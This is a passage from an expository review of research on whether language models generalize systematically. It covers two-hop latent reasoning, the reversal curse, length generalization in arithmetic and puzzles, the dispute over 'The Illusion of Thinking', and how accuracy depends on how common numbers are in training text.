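Whether the model goes through the middle step or straight to the answer seems to depend on how it represents the words. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and some relations between words correspond to adding roughly the same list each time. For example, the change from "man" to "king" resembles the change from "woman" to "queen". When a single shift of this kind led from a task's inputs to its final answers, the model tended to go straight to the answer. How well such a shift fitted a task accounted for about 65% of the variation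 between tasks in how visible the middle step was.

The logit lens can show that a word is present without showing that the model uses it, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also intervened. They copied the model's internal state while it was finding the German opposite of one word, at the point where the middle step was clearest, and inserted it while the model was finding the Spanish opposite of another word. The original answer lost most of its support, and the Spanish opposite of the first word gained some, as expected if the model translates whatever middle word it finds. But the German opposite of that word gained about as much, so the copied state evidently also carried information about its original task.

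The direct route resembles the stored list that Goodale and Mascarenhas imagined, which gives right answers without any general ability. A model that goes through the middle step should be better at new pairs of facts, because it can combine each fact with any other. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect this but did not test it.

### When the input states both facts

In most of these tasks, the model has to recall facts from its parameters. Another kind of two-hop question states every fact in the input, so the model only has to connect two sentences. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed a version that is about as easy as possible. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the seventh asks when one of these other people was born. For example, if Ana was born in 1987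 and Ben was born in the same year as Ana, then Ben was born in 1987. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on one trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were Transformers and others were linear models, which need less compute because they compress all the preceding text into a memory of fixed size. Guessing would score 33.3%, and all the models scored within five points of that except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which reached about 50%. A model would score 50% if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise.

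All the models could find a birth year in the text, so the failure came from connecting the sentences. When five sentences gave five people's birth years and the question asked for one, every model scored at least 99%. Allen-Zhu then scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences. The Transformers still answered at least 99.5% of the one-step questions correctly but lost most of their advantage over guessing on the two-step ones. Using cities or colleges instead of birth years, or wording the question differently, gave similar results.

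These were base models that had to answer directly, so the experiment tests "pre-training alone" in its strictest sense. It shows that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of good web text can do well on standard benchmarks and still be barely able to make the simplest connection between facts it knows.

This result doesn't show that much larger models would fail. Accuracy began to rise only at the largest size tested, which gives no reason to expect a ceiling at 50%, but a gain of one point above chance is too small to predict how fast accuracy would rise. The training was also short by commercial standards. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 15 times as much text. GPT-3 is hard to compare with the largest model tested because it had over 20 times as many parameters but was trained on less than a third as many tokens.

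Greenblatt (2026) tested a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. He gave it tables of all the facts a question might need, such as the winner of a Nobel Prize in each year, and had it answer without writing any steps. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model chained two or three lookups perfectly and four with more than 75% accuracy. Transformers can therefore learn to connect facts in their input. But Opus 4.5 had gone through extensive post-training, so the result doesn't show whether a larger base model could do this without it.

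Allen-Zhu suspects that a skill missing after pre-training is hard to add later, and recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text well before the trillion-token mark. If that is right, it matters whether the text contains such examples, as well as how much text there is.

### When the model has to recall both facts

When a test relies on facts a model learned in training, rather than facts stated in the prompt, the model may also have learned the answer to the whole question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" merely because her name and that country often occur together. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose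 subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

A stricter solution is to teach the model invented facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. When the models could write out their steps, they answered two-hop questions about them well. When they had to answer directly, they failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pre-training. How a model learned a fact apparently affects whether it can combine that fact with another.

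Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by controlling all of the pre-training. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. Small models trained from scratch on short biographies of these people recalled single facts with about 97% accuracy. They scored about 1% on questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Model size (124, 354 or 774 million parameters) made no difference.

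The researchers then added sentences to the pre-training text that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76% on two-hop questions about people in this group who were not in the later fine-tuning data. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% under all nine formats that Karmim and colleagues tried. With the best mixture, the models scored 1% on these combinations even though they still knew 82% of the single facts. With some formats, they also forgot many of the single facts, which would be enough to explain the failure in those cases.

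The models seem to have learned combined facts about particular people. A general way of combining facts should have worked for anyone whose facts they knew, and perhaps for three-step questions, on which they scored about 1 or 2% throughout. Adding sentences that named the friend did not help by itself, but adding sentences that went straight from the person to the friend's birthday did. That fits the direct route that Khandelwal and Pavlick observed.

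Karmim and colleagues argue that more parameters wouldn't help, because they can't supply a missing training signal. This goes further than their evidence, since their largest model had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. They also acknowledge that ordinary text may contain related facts close together often enough to have the same effect as the sentences they added.

Researchers treat stored facts separately because earlier studies had found that models that fail to combine stored facts can still combine facts given in the input. The small base models that Allen-Zhu tested also had trouble with facts in the input, so this difference may depend on the model's size and training.

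### Why the second fact is harder

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that the two facts in a question don't matter equally. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 5% only individually. The table shows its scores on new questions and those of a modified version, the looped model.

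| First fact seen in combinations? | Second fact seen in combinations? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to which layers look up each fact. If a model is asked when Barack's wife was born, its lower layers look up his wife and produce an internal representation of Michelle. Its upper layers then have to use that representation to look up her birth year. But when the model learned Michelle's birth year as a single fact, the lower layers looked it up and the upper layers only passed it on. The upper layers can use the fact only if training has included questions that need it as a second step.

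Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's representation of the middle entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the model increasingly gave the right answer despite the swap, and its accuracy on new questions also rose, so the first step was working. The second experiment compared how the upper layers handle single facts and two-hop questions. For single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final layer's numbers almost perfectly from those at layer five, so the upper layers were doing little more than converting a finished result. The formula fitted much less well for two-hop questions.

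The looped model uses the same four layers twice. Any facts about Michelle stored in those layers are therefore available in both passes, which is why the failures largely disappear. On real facts from Wikidata, a public database, looped models scored between 62% and 79% on questions whose second fact had not appeared in any combination during training. This fix is a change to the network's design, so making an ordinary Transformer larger would not automatically provide it.

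Looping only partly solves the problem. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to models that share parameters between layers and had already learned to answer two-hop questions. The models could often combine a new fact with an old one straight away if the new fact came first, but they failed if it came second, even though they had correctly found the middle entity. To use new facts in the second position, they needed either much more training or many more examples of the new facts in combination.

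He and colleagues also tested a question close to one that Khandelwal and Pavlick had left open. One of their training sets produced a model that did well on new combinations of the original facts without ever computing the middle entity. But after learning new facts, this model could not combine them with old ones. At least in small networks, computing the middle entity seems to make a model better at using new knowledge, and a test on familiar facts can't reveal this difference.

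### What large models can do without writing steps

Large commercial models have become much better at combining facts from memory. Greenblatt required models to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions were chosen so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two-hop questions right | Three-hop questions right |
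|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got their scores with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers contain no information but give the model more tokens over which to compute, and adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. This suggests that the model has some ability to combine facts but has trouble fitting both lookups into its computation when it must answer immediately.

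Some of the remaining errors are probably failures of knowledge, because these figures measure accuracy on all questions, including those whose separate facts the model may not know. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's score is less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be turned off. Greenblatt started its reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he sees a small chance that it sometimes reasoned undetected.

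In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling with this kind of task. He proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered correctly 128 times out of 128. This question is easier than a true two-hop question, because a model can look up the two numbers independently and then add them. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did.

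These models can combine facts, though small networks and fine-tuned ones often fail. One likely reason is that a well-known fact occurs in pre-training text in many forms, including as the second step of a longer chain, while a newly taught fact does not. Zhang and colleagues' account implies that only the second fact needs to have appeared as a second step. An invented fact should therefore work in the first position if the second fact is familiar, which would help explain the mixed results of Balesni, Korbak and Evans. But nobody outside the companies can check what the commercial models were trained on, and post-training may also have contributed.

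A gap remains in models released in 2026. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions with four steps, at least one of them mathematical. One question asks which party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, N is 35 and the party is Fine Gael. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 got 49% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55%, compared with 25% for guessing.

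When the models could answer all four steps of a question separately, their direct answers to the full question were still right only about 60% of the time on average, a compositionality gap of about 40%. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut the gap by more than half. These figures aren't comparable with those for two-hop questions, since four steps offer more chances to go wrong.

### The reversal curse

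Combining facts sometimes requires using one of them backward. Someone who knows Tom Cruise's birth date and that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can say when Pfeiffer's son was born if they can identify her son as Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this, even when asked only who her son is.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on invented facts about people. For 30 people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter model completed new prompts correctly.

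| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The training data also included facts about other people in both orders, to show the model that such sentences are reversible, but this did not help. The researchers also tried a larger dataset, and prompt tuning instead of ordinary fine-tuning on another model, Llama-7b, but neither helped.

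Exact-match scoring could have missed partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name when given the description. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three training runs each. The correct name was not detectably more likely than a random one in any of the 12 runs. The scaling curve is flat at zero, a much clearer negative result than the flat curves in semantic parsing.

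GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its input, so the difficulty lies in retrieving what the model has stored. This makes the reversal curse only indirect evidence about systematic generalization. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with the ability to form both orders of a sentence. GPT-3 can do that with a sentence about Daphne Barrington, but it can't retrieve her name from her description.

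Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts is also quite different from pre-training, so Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on knowledge from pre-training by asking about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4's post-training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance. The likely reason is that text about Tom Cruise sometimes mentions his mother, while very little text names her first and then him. Models would not have this problem with facts that often appear in both orders.

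Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, expect the reversal curse to persist even if a model is trained on the entire internet. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, so the text will always state some facts in only one direction. The team got much better results on reversal tasks by also training the model on reversed text, with names kept intact.

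### Why models learn facts in one direction

Most explanations begin with the training objective, which *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identified as a partial cause. A model that predicts text from left to right learns from "A is B" to produce B after seeing A, but nothing in that sentence directly trains it to produce A after seeing B (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified Transformer. If the training data contain only the forward direction, the part of the network that would store the reverse ends up at exactly zero, and the model does not prefer the right answer to any other.

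If the training objective causes the reversal failure, models that learn to fill gaps using the text on both sides should do better. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT, an early model of this kind, did not have this problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared the objectives on several sets of invented facts. Ordinary left-to-right training gave almost no correct reversals, even on a set where the model saw nearly all the other facts in both directions. On the fictional celebrities from the original study, BERT got 86% of reversals right. A left-to-right model got 45% right when each training example began with a copy of the sentence that had some words blanked out.

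This improvement depended on training the model to fill in A. When Coda-Forno and colleagues blanked out other words but never A, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%. The models had learned the reverse direction because they were trained on it, much as the small networks of Zhang and colleagues could use a fact as the second of two only after training with it in that position.

The model also seems to store the two directions separately. Its internal states for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart, whereas they should be more alike than its states for unrelated facts if the model stored a single fact that it could read either way. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used a linear test to look for a consistent step from any fact to its reverse, like the step from "man" to "king". They found none, though the test could have missed a more complicated link.

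## Do the models carry a procedure over to longer problems?

Adding two long numbers requires repeating the same small operation many times, whereas a two-hop question requires only one combination. Applying a procedure from short problems to longer ones is a case of productivity, which SCAN's length split also tests. Researchers often call it length generalization.

A low score on long problems can mean that the model has no general procedure, or that it has one but sometimes makes mistakes in applying it, as people do in long sums. The pattern of mistakes helps to tell which.

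### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3's accuracy on addition fell from 80% with three digits to about 25% with four and 9% with five, which is too steep a drop for occasional slips to explain. At its three-digit accuracy of about 93% per digit, it would have scored 74% on four digits and 69% on five. Its actual scores imply about 71% and 62% per digit, so it was worse at each column when there were more columns.

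A search of the training text had found hardly any of the test problems, so GPT-3 seems to have had a way of calculating that worked for short numbers but not longer ones. It also depended heavily on examples in the prompt. In Brown and colleagues' tests of four-digit addition, it scored 4% with no examples, 14% with one and 25.5% with the full set. The examples contained only problems and answers, so they probably helped GPT-3 recognize the task more than they taught it a method.

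Part of the trouble was how GPT-3 received the numbers. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that a fixed vocabulary of tokens splits large numbers unpredictably, so the digits of two numbers may not line up. It adds that GPT-3 could still add some long numbers that are common in text, such as 12345678 and 87654321. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tried splitting every number into separate digits. This helped GPT-2, an earlier and much smaller model, a lot when the researchers fine-tuned it on sums. But GPT-3 did worse when they put split numbers in its prompt, presumably because it had learned what it knew about sums from numbers in their ordinary form.

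Later base models have no trouble with small numbers. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, without instruction tuning, got every simple addition and subtraction right. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had got half of its two-digit sums wrong. Pre-training had evidently improved in some way other than model size, but simple sums can't show whether the newer models' method works for numbers of any length.

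### Fine-tuning on short problems

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses two tasks that a simple procedure solves at any length. One is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The answer for 0 1 1 0 1 is yes. You can find it by starting at "even", reading from left to right, and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. The other is to run a short program whose variables are all true or false. If the program sets `a = True`, then `b = not a`, then `c = a and b`, the value of `c` is false.

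They fine-tuned four sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. For parity, they trained the models on strings of 10 to 21 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. For the programs, they trained on lengths of 3 to 8 and tested on lengths of up to 19. All the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but got rapidly worse at longer ones. The largest model failed in much the same way as the smallest, despite having more than 250 times as many parameters.

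In a further experiment, Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of 1s. After training on strings with 10 to 20 ones, a model was always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. Every string was the same length, so length does not explain the failures. Anil and colleagues infer that, instead of learning the procedure, the model counts the 1s all at once and then maps the count to an answer. Learning that 15 is odd and 16 is even would not help such a model with 23.

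Similarly, models coped with programs that had more lines than the training programs if the longest chain of lines that depended on one another was no longer than in training. A Transformer processes all the lines of its input in parallel, which suits programs with many lines but only short chains of dependence.

Ordinary testing, on problems of familiar length, would not have revealed any of this. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data while varying two training settings, the learning rate and the batch size. The resulting models performed almost equally well at familiar lengths but very differently at unfamiliar ones.

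Fine-tuning taught the models to write the running parity after each digit, which turns a long problem into many easy ones, but they still failed on longer strings. They even got early steps wrong, although these were the same steps as in a short string. Accumulated errors can't explain these early mistakes. The models seem to have had trouble finding the digit each step needed when there were more digits around it. Padding the short training examples to the length of the long ones helped only partly.

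Written steps in the prompt worked much better. Anil and colleagues presented parity as a story about a coin that each person in turn either flips or doesn't flip. The prompt included a few short examples that stated after each person whether the coin showed heads or tails. With these examples and no fine-tuning, a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters could follow up to 20 flips with accuracy well above chance. The story numbered each flip and the model copied the numbers into its steps, which probably helped it keep its place. When Anil and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on such prompts, its error rate stayed roughly the same from one step to the next, as one would expect if it had learned the procedure but sometimes made mistakes.

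This success was limited to some tasks. On the true-or-false programs, the same model did poorly even with written steps in its prompt, and fine-tuning made it struggle with longer problems again. Anil and colleagues describe the ability modestly, as matching a template of variable length. As with least-to-most prompting, the researchers had worked out the template themselves.

### Problems as computation graphs

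In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty more generally by drawing each problem as a computation graph. Each value in the calculation is a point, and arrows connect it to the values used to compute it. To multiply 7 by 49, one first computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The graph's depth is the number of operations in its longest chain, which here runs from the 9 through 63, the carried 6 and 34 to the final answer. Its average parallelism is the number of points divided by the depth, which measures how much of the calculation can be done at the same time.

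There were two other tasks besides multiplication. In Einstein's puzzle, the model uses clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" to work out who lives where and what each person owns. In the other, the model chooses numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves this by working backward through the list.

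Without exemplars, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest ones tested, which for multiplication had at most five digits. Exemplars with only questions and answers helped little or not at all. Dziri and colleagues conclude that pre-training is not enough to teach models to combine basic operations. But all these models had also gone through post-training, so the experiment shows that pre-training and post-training together were not enough in early 2023.

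Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. It solved nearly all problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on those with wider or deeper computation graphs. The result was the same when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they kept training long after the scores had stopped improving to see whether a general method would emerge late, as it sometimes does in small networks.

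Their explanation is that the models match parts of a problem to calculations they have seen. To test it, they took each value in a model's worked solution, together with all the steps leading up to it, and checked how often the same piece of calculation occurred in the training data. Pieces from solutions with right answers occurred there considerably more often than pieces from solutions with wrong ones. This is a correlation, and common calculations may be easier for other reasons, such as having fewer carries. Four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, gave a more direct sign of memorization. In 82% of the cases where the model's answer was right, its working contained at least one error, so the working can't have produced the answer.

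Another finding by Dziri and colleagues is evidence against pure matching. When a value was wrong, the model had more often calculated it correctly from an earlier wrong value than miscalculated it from correct ones. They see this as a failure to combine steps, but a person who makes one mistake in a long multiplication and does the remaining steps correctly would produce the same pattern of errors.

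*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples* (Saparov et al., 2023) reports a comparable test of four models, including PaLM, on logical proofs. The prompt contained simple worked proofs, and the models had to write proofs that were deeper (more steps in a row) or wider (more premises in a step). The models could combine rules of deduction that the examples had shown separately, but they had difficulty with proofs longer than those in the prompt. They also needed explicit examples before they could argue by cases or by contradiction. Similarly, on SCAN, pre-trained models learned to use "jump" in new combinations but still failed on longer commands.

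### The argument that errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that success must fall quickly as problems get longer. Suppose that a model makes an error at each step with probability ε, and that once it has gone wrong it returns to the correct value with probability at most c. Let s_n be the probability that it is right after n steps. If it was right before a step, it stays right with probability 1 − ε, and if it was wrong, it recovers with probability at most c. Therefore

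`s_n ≤ (1 − ε) × s_(n−1) + c × (1 − s_(n−1))`

If a model has probability ε of making an error at each step and cannot recover from one, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. A similar result holds for separate calculations that must all be right, such as the rows of a long multiplication.

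The argument assumes that the error rate stays the same however long the problem is. For separate calculations it also assumes that errors are independent, and for chains of steps it assumes that a model that has gone wrong recovers only by luck. Dziri and colleagues defend the last assumption for their own tasks, where a wrong intermediate value seldom leads to the right answer, but it does not hold for a model that checks its work. If a model had an error rate (ε) of 1% and a 5% chance (c) of recovering at each step, its predicted accuracy on longer and longer problems would approach c / (c + ε), or 83%, rather than zero.

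Even where the assumptions hold, they don't imply that models must fail at any particular length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. With step accuracy p and no recovery, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of

`H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)`

steps. This is about 69 steps when p is 99%, 690 when it is 99.9% and 6,900 when it is 99.99%. Improvements that look negligible on single steps can therefore make a great difference to long tasks. The paper also tested models and found that their accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct mistakes, so neither simplification describes them well.

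The formula also applies to people, who make errors at some rate. It can explain why a model that has learned a procedure fails on long problems, but it gives no reason to think that the model never learned one.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The argument started again in June 2025, this time about reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be varied. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

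On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight or nine disks. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models but eventually failed too. As they neared the size at which they failed, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, did not help.

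The case for a basic limitation rested partly on flawed tests. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. They later dropped these cases and noted that models mostly failed from three pairs onward, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

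Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the full list of moves was too long. One model wrote that the pattern continues but that it would stop to keep the answer short. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The models failed well before that, which Lawsen attributed to their misjudging how much room they had. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came early. With eight disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Stopping to save space would not explain these mistakes, because it would only leave the list incomplete.

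Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so long answers weren't the whole problem. On River Crossing, however, it could reliably solve a puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. That solution takes nearly 200 moves but is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So a reasoning model can correctly repeat a simple procedure many times, and a short puzzle can be harder for it than a long one.

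Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. In only a few trials, several models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The result shows that the models knew the procedure, but they may have memorized the program, which appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would hide what they wanted to measure, whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Stating the rule for every size and following it are both general abilities of some kind, so both matter for systematic generalization, but these models were much better at stating the rule.

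### Why accuracy collapses

Small errors can add up to a sudden collapse in accuracy on longer problems, even if the model's procedure still applies to them. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) assumes that attention, which a Transformer uses to pick out the parts of its input that matter for the next token, always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. The resulting errors accumulate over a long input, and the model produces a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold.

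Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

`accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × L²))`

where L is the length of the problem. The table compares this with independent errors, with both set to give 55% at length 50.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
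|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 100% |
| 25 | 74% | 96% |
| 50 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% |

Accumulating errors leave short problems almost untouched and then cause a steep fall, even though nothing about the model's method has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with written reasoning, on eight tasks using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included multiplication, the list problem that Dziri and colleagues used, and a Tower of Hanoi with the disks relabeled so that a memorized solution would not work. The prompts for the list problem and the Tower of Hanoi stated the method. Accuracy still fell with length. The formula fitted most of the curves well, but the formula for independent errors did not. They conclude that the models fail because noise accumulates, not because they are unable to combine steps.

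A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves, so a good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. Better evidence comes from changing the prompt. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash write numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Labels should help if the model has trouble finding the right digit, a problem Anil and colleagues had also seen in models fine-tuned on written steps.

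The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with the length of the numbers. It fitted again when the prompt specified a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths when the prompt doesn't specify one. If so, even a capable reasoning model did not apply a single addition procedure at all lengths, although it could follow one when told to.

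### Long problems in newer models

Models can now add much longer numbers than GPT-3 could before they start to go wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and most of the models in the study made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. The researchers asked for just the answer and do not report whether the models could reason at length first. The models date from 2025, so the best ones of late 2026 may well do better.

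Misalignment and close carry errors account for 88% of Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as though one of them had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10. Most of Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

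Close carry errors look like slips. In problems with 15 close-carry columns, the models often behaved roughly as if each column had the same small, independent risk of error. Misalignment means losing one's place in the number, and it depends partly on how the digits are grouped into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that no shorter group was left over. A person who had learned column addition would not find 30 digits easier than 29. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that two small Qwen3.5 models also did better on multiplication problems without carries.

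Tools remove most of the difficulty with addition. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python program and was far more accurate. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. The model still has to recognize the problem and write a general program, but the computer runs that program on the long numbers.

Even when models write out their reasoning, there is still a limit to how long a puzzle they can solve. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of.

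A system built around a model can solve much longer problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system made separate model calls for each move, so no call had to process a long history. For each move, it collected answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes, and it discarded answers that showed signs of trouble.

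Voting works because it corrects errors, a possibility that the compounding argument leaves out. Suppose a model gets a move wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent. If the winning answer needs a lead of four votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is at most about (1/99)^4, or one in 96 million. All million moves would then be right about 99% of the time. Voting would not help with a move that the model usually gets wrong, so the model must be reliable at every step. But the system, not the model, divided the task into steps and kept track of the position, which is the part of long problems where models have done worst.

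## How far does success depend on what was common in the training text?

Besides using long problems to test whether a model can keep applying a rule, researchers can keep the problems short and vary how familiar they are. The rule for multiplying by 23 is the same as the rule for multiplying by 24, so a model that has learned it should do equally well with both, even if one number is much more common in its training text. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks that learn by association to do well on common combinations and badly on rare ones. This is hard to test because rare combinations are often more difficult for other reasons too.

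### Common and rare numbers

To relate accuracy to frequency, one needs a model whose training text is public. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the 800 gigabytes of English documents it was trained on. They then asked GPT-J to add and multiply. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They defined the performance gap as

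`accuracy with the most common 10% of first numbers − accuracy with the least common 10%`

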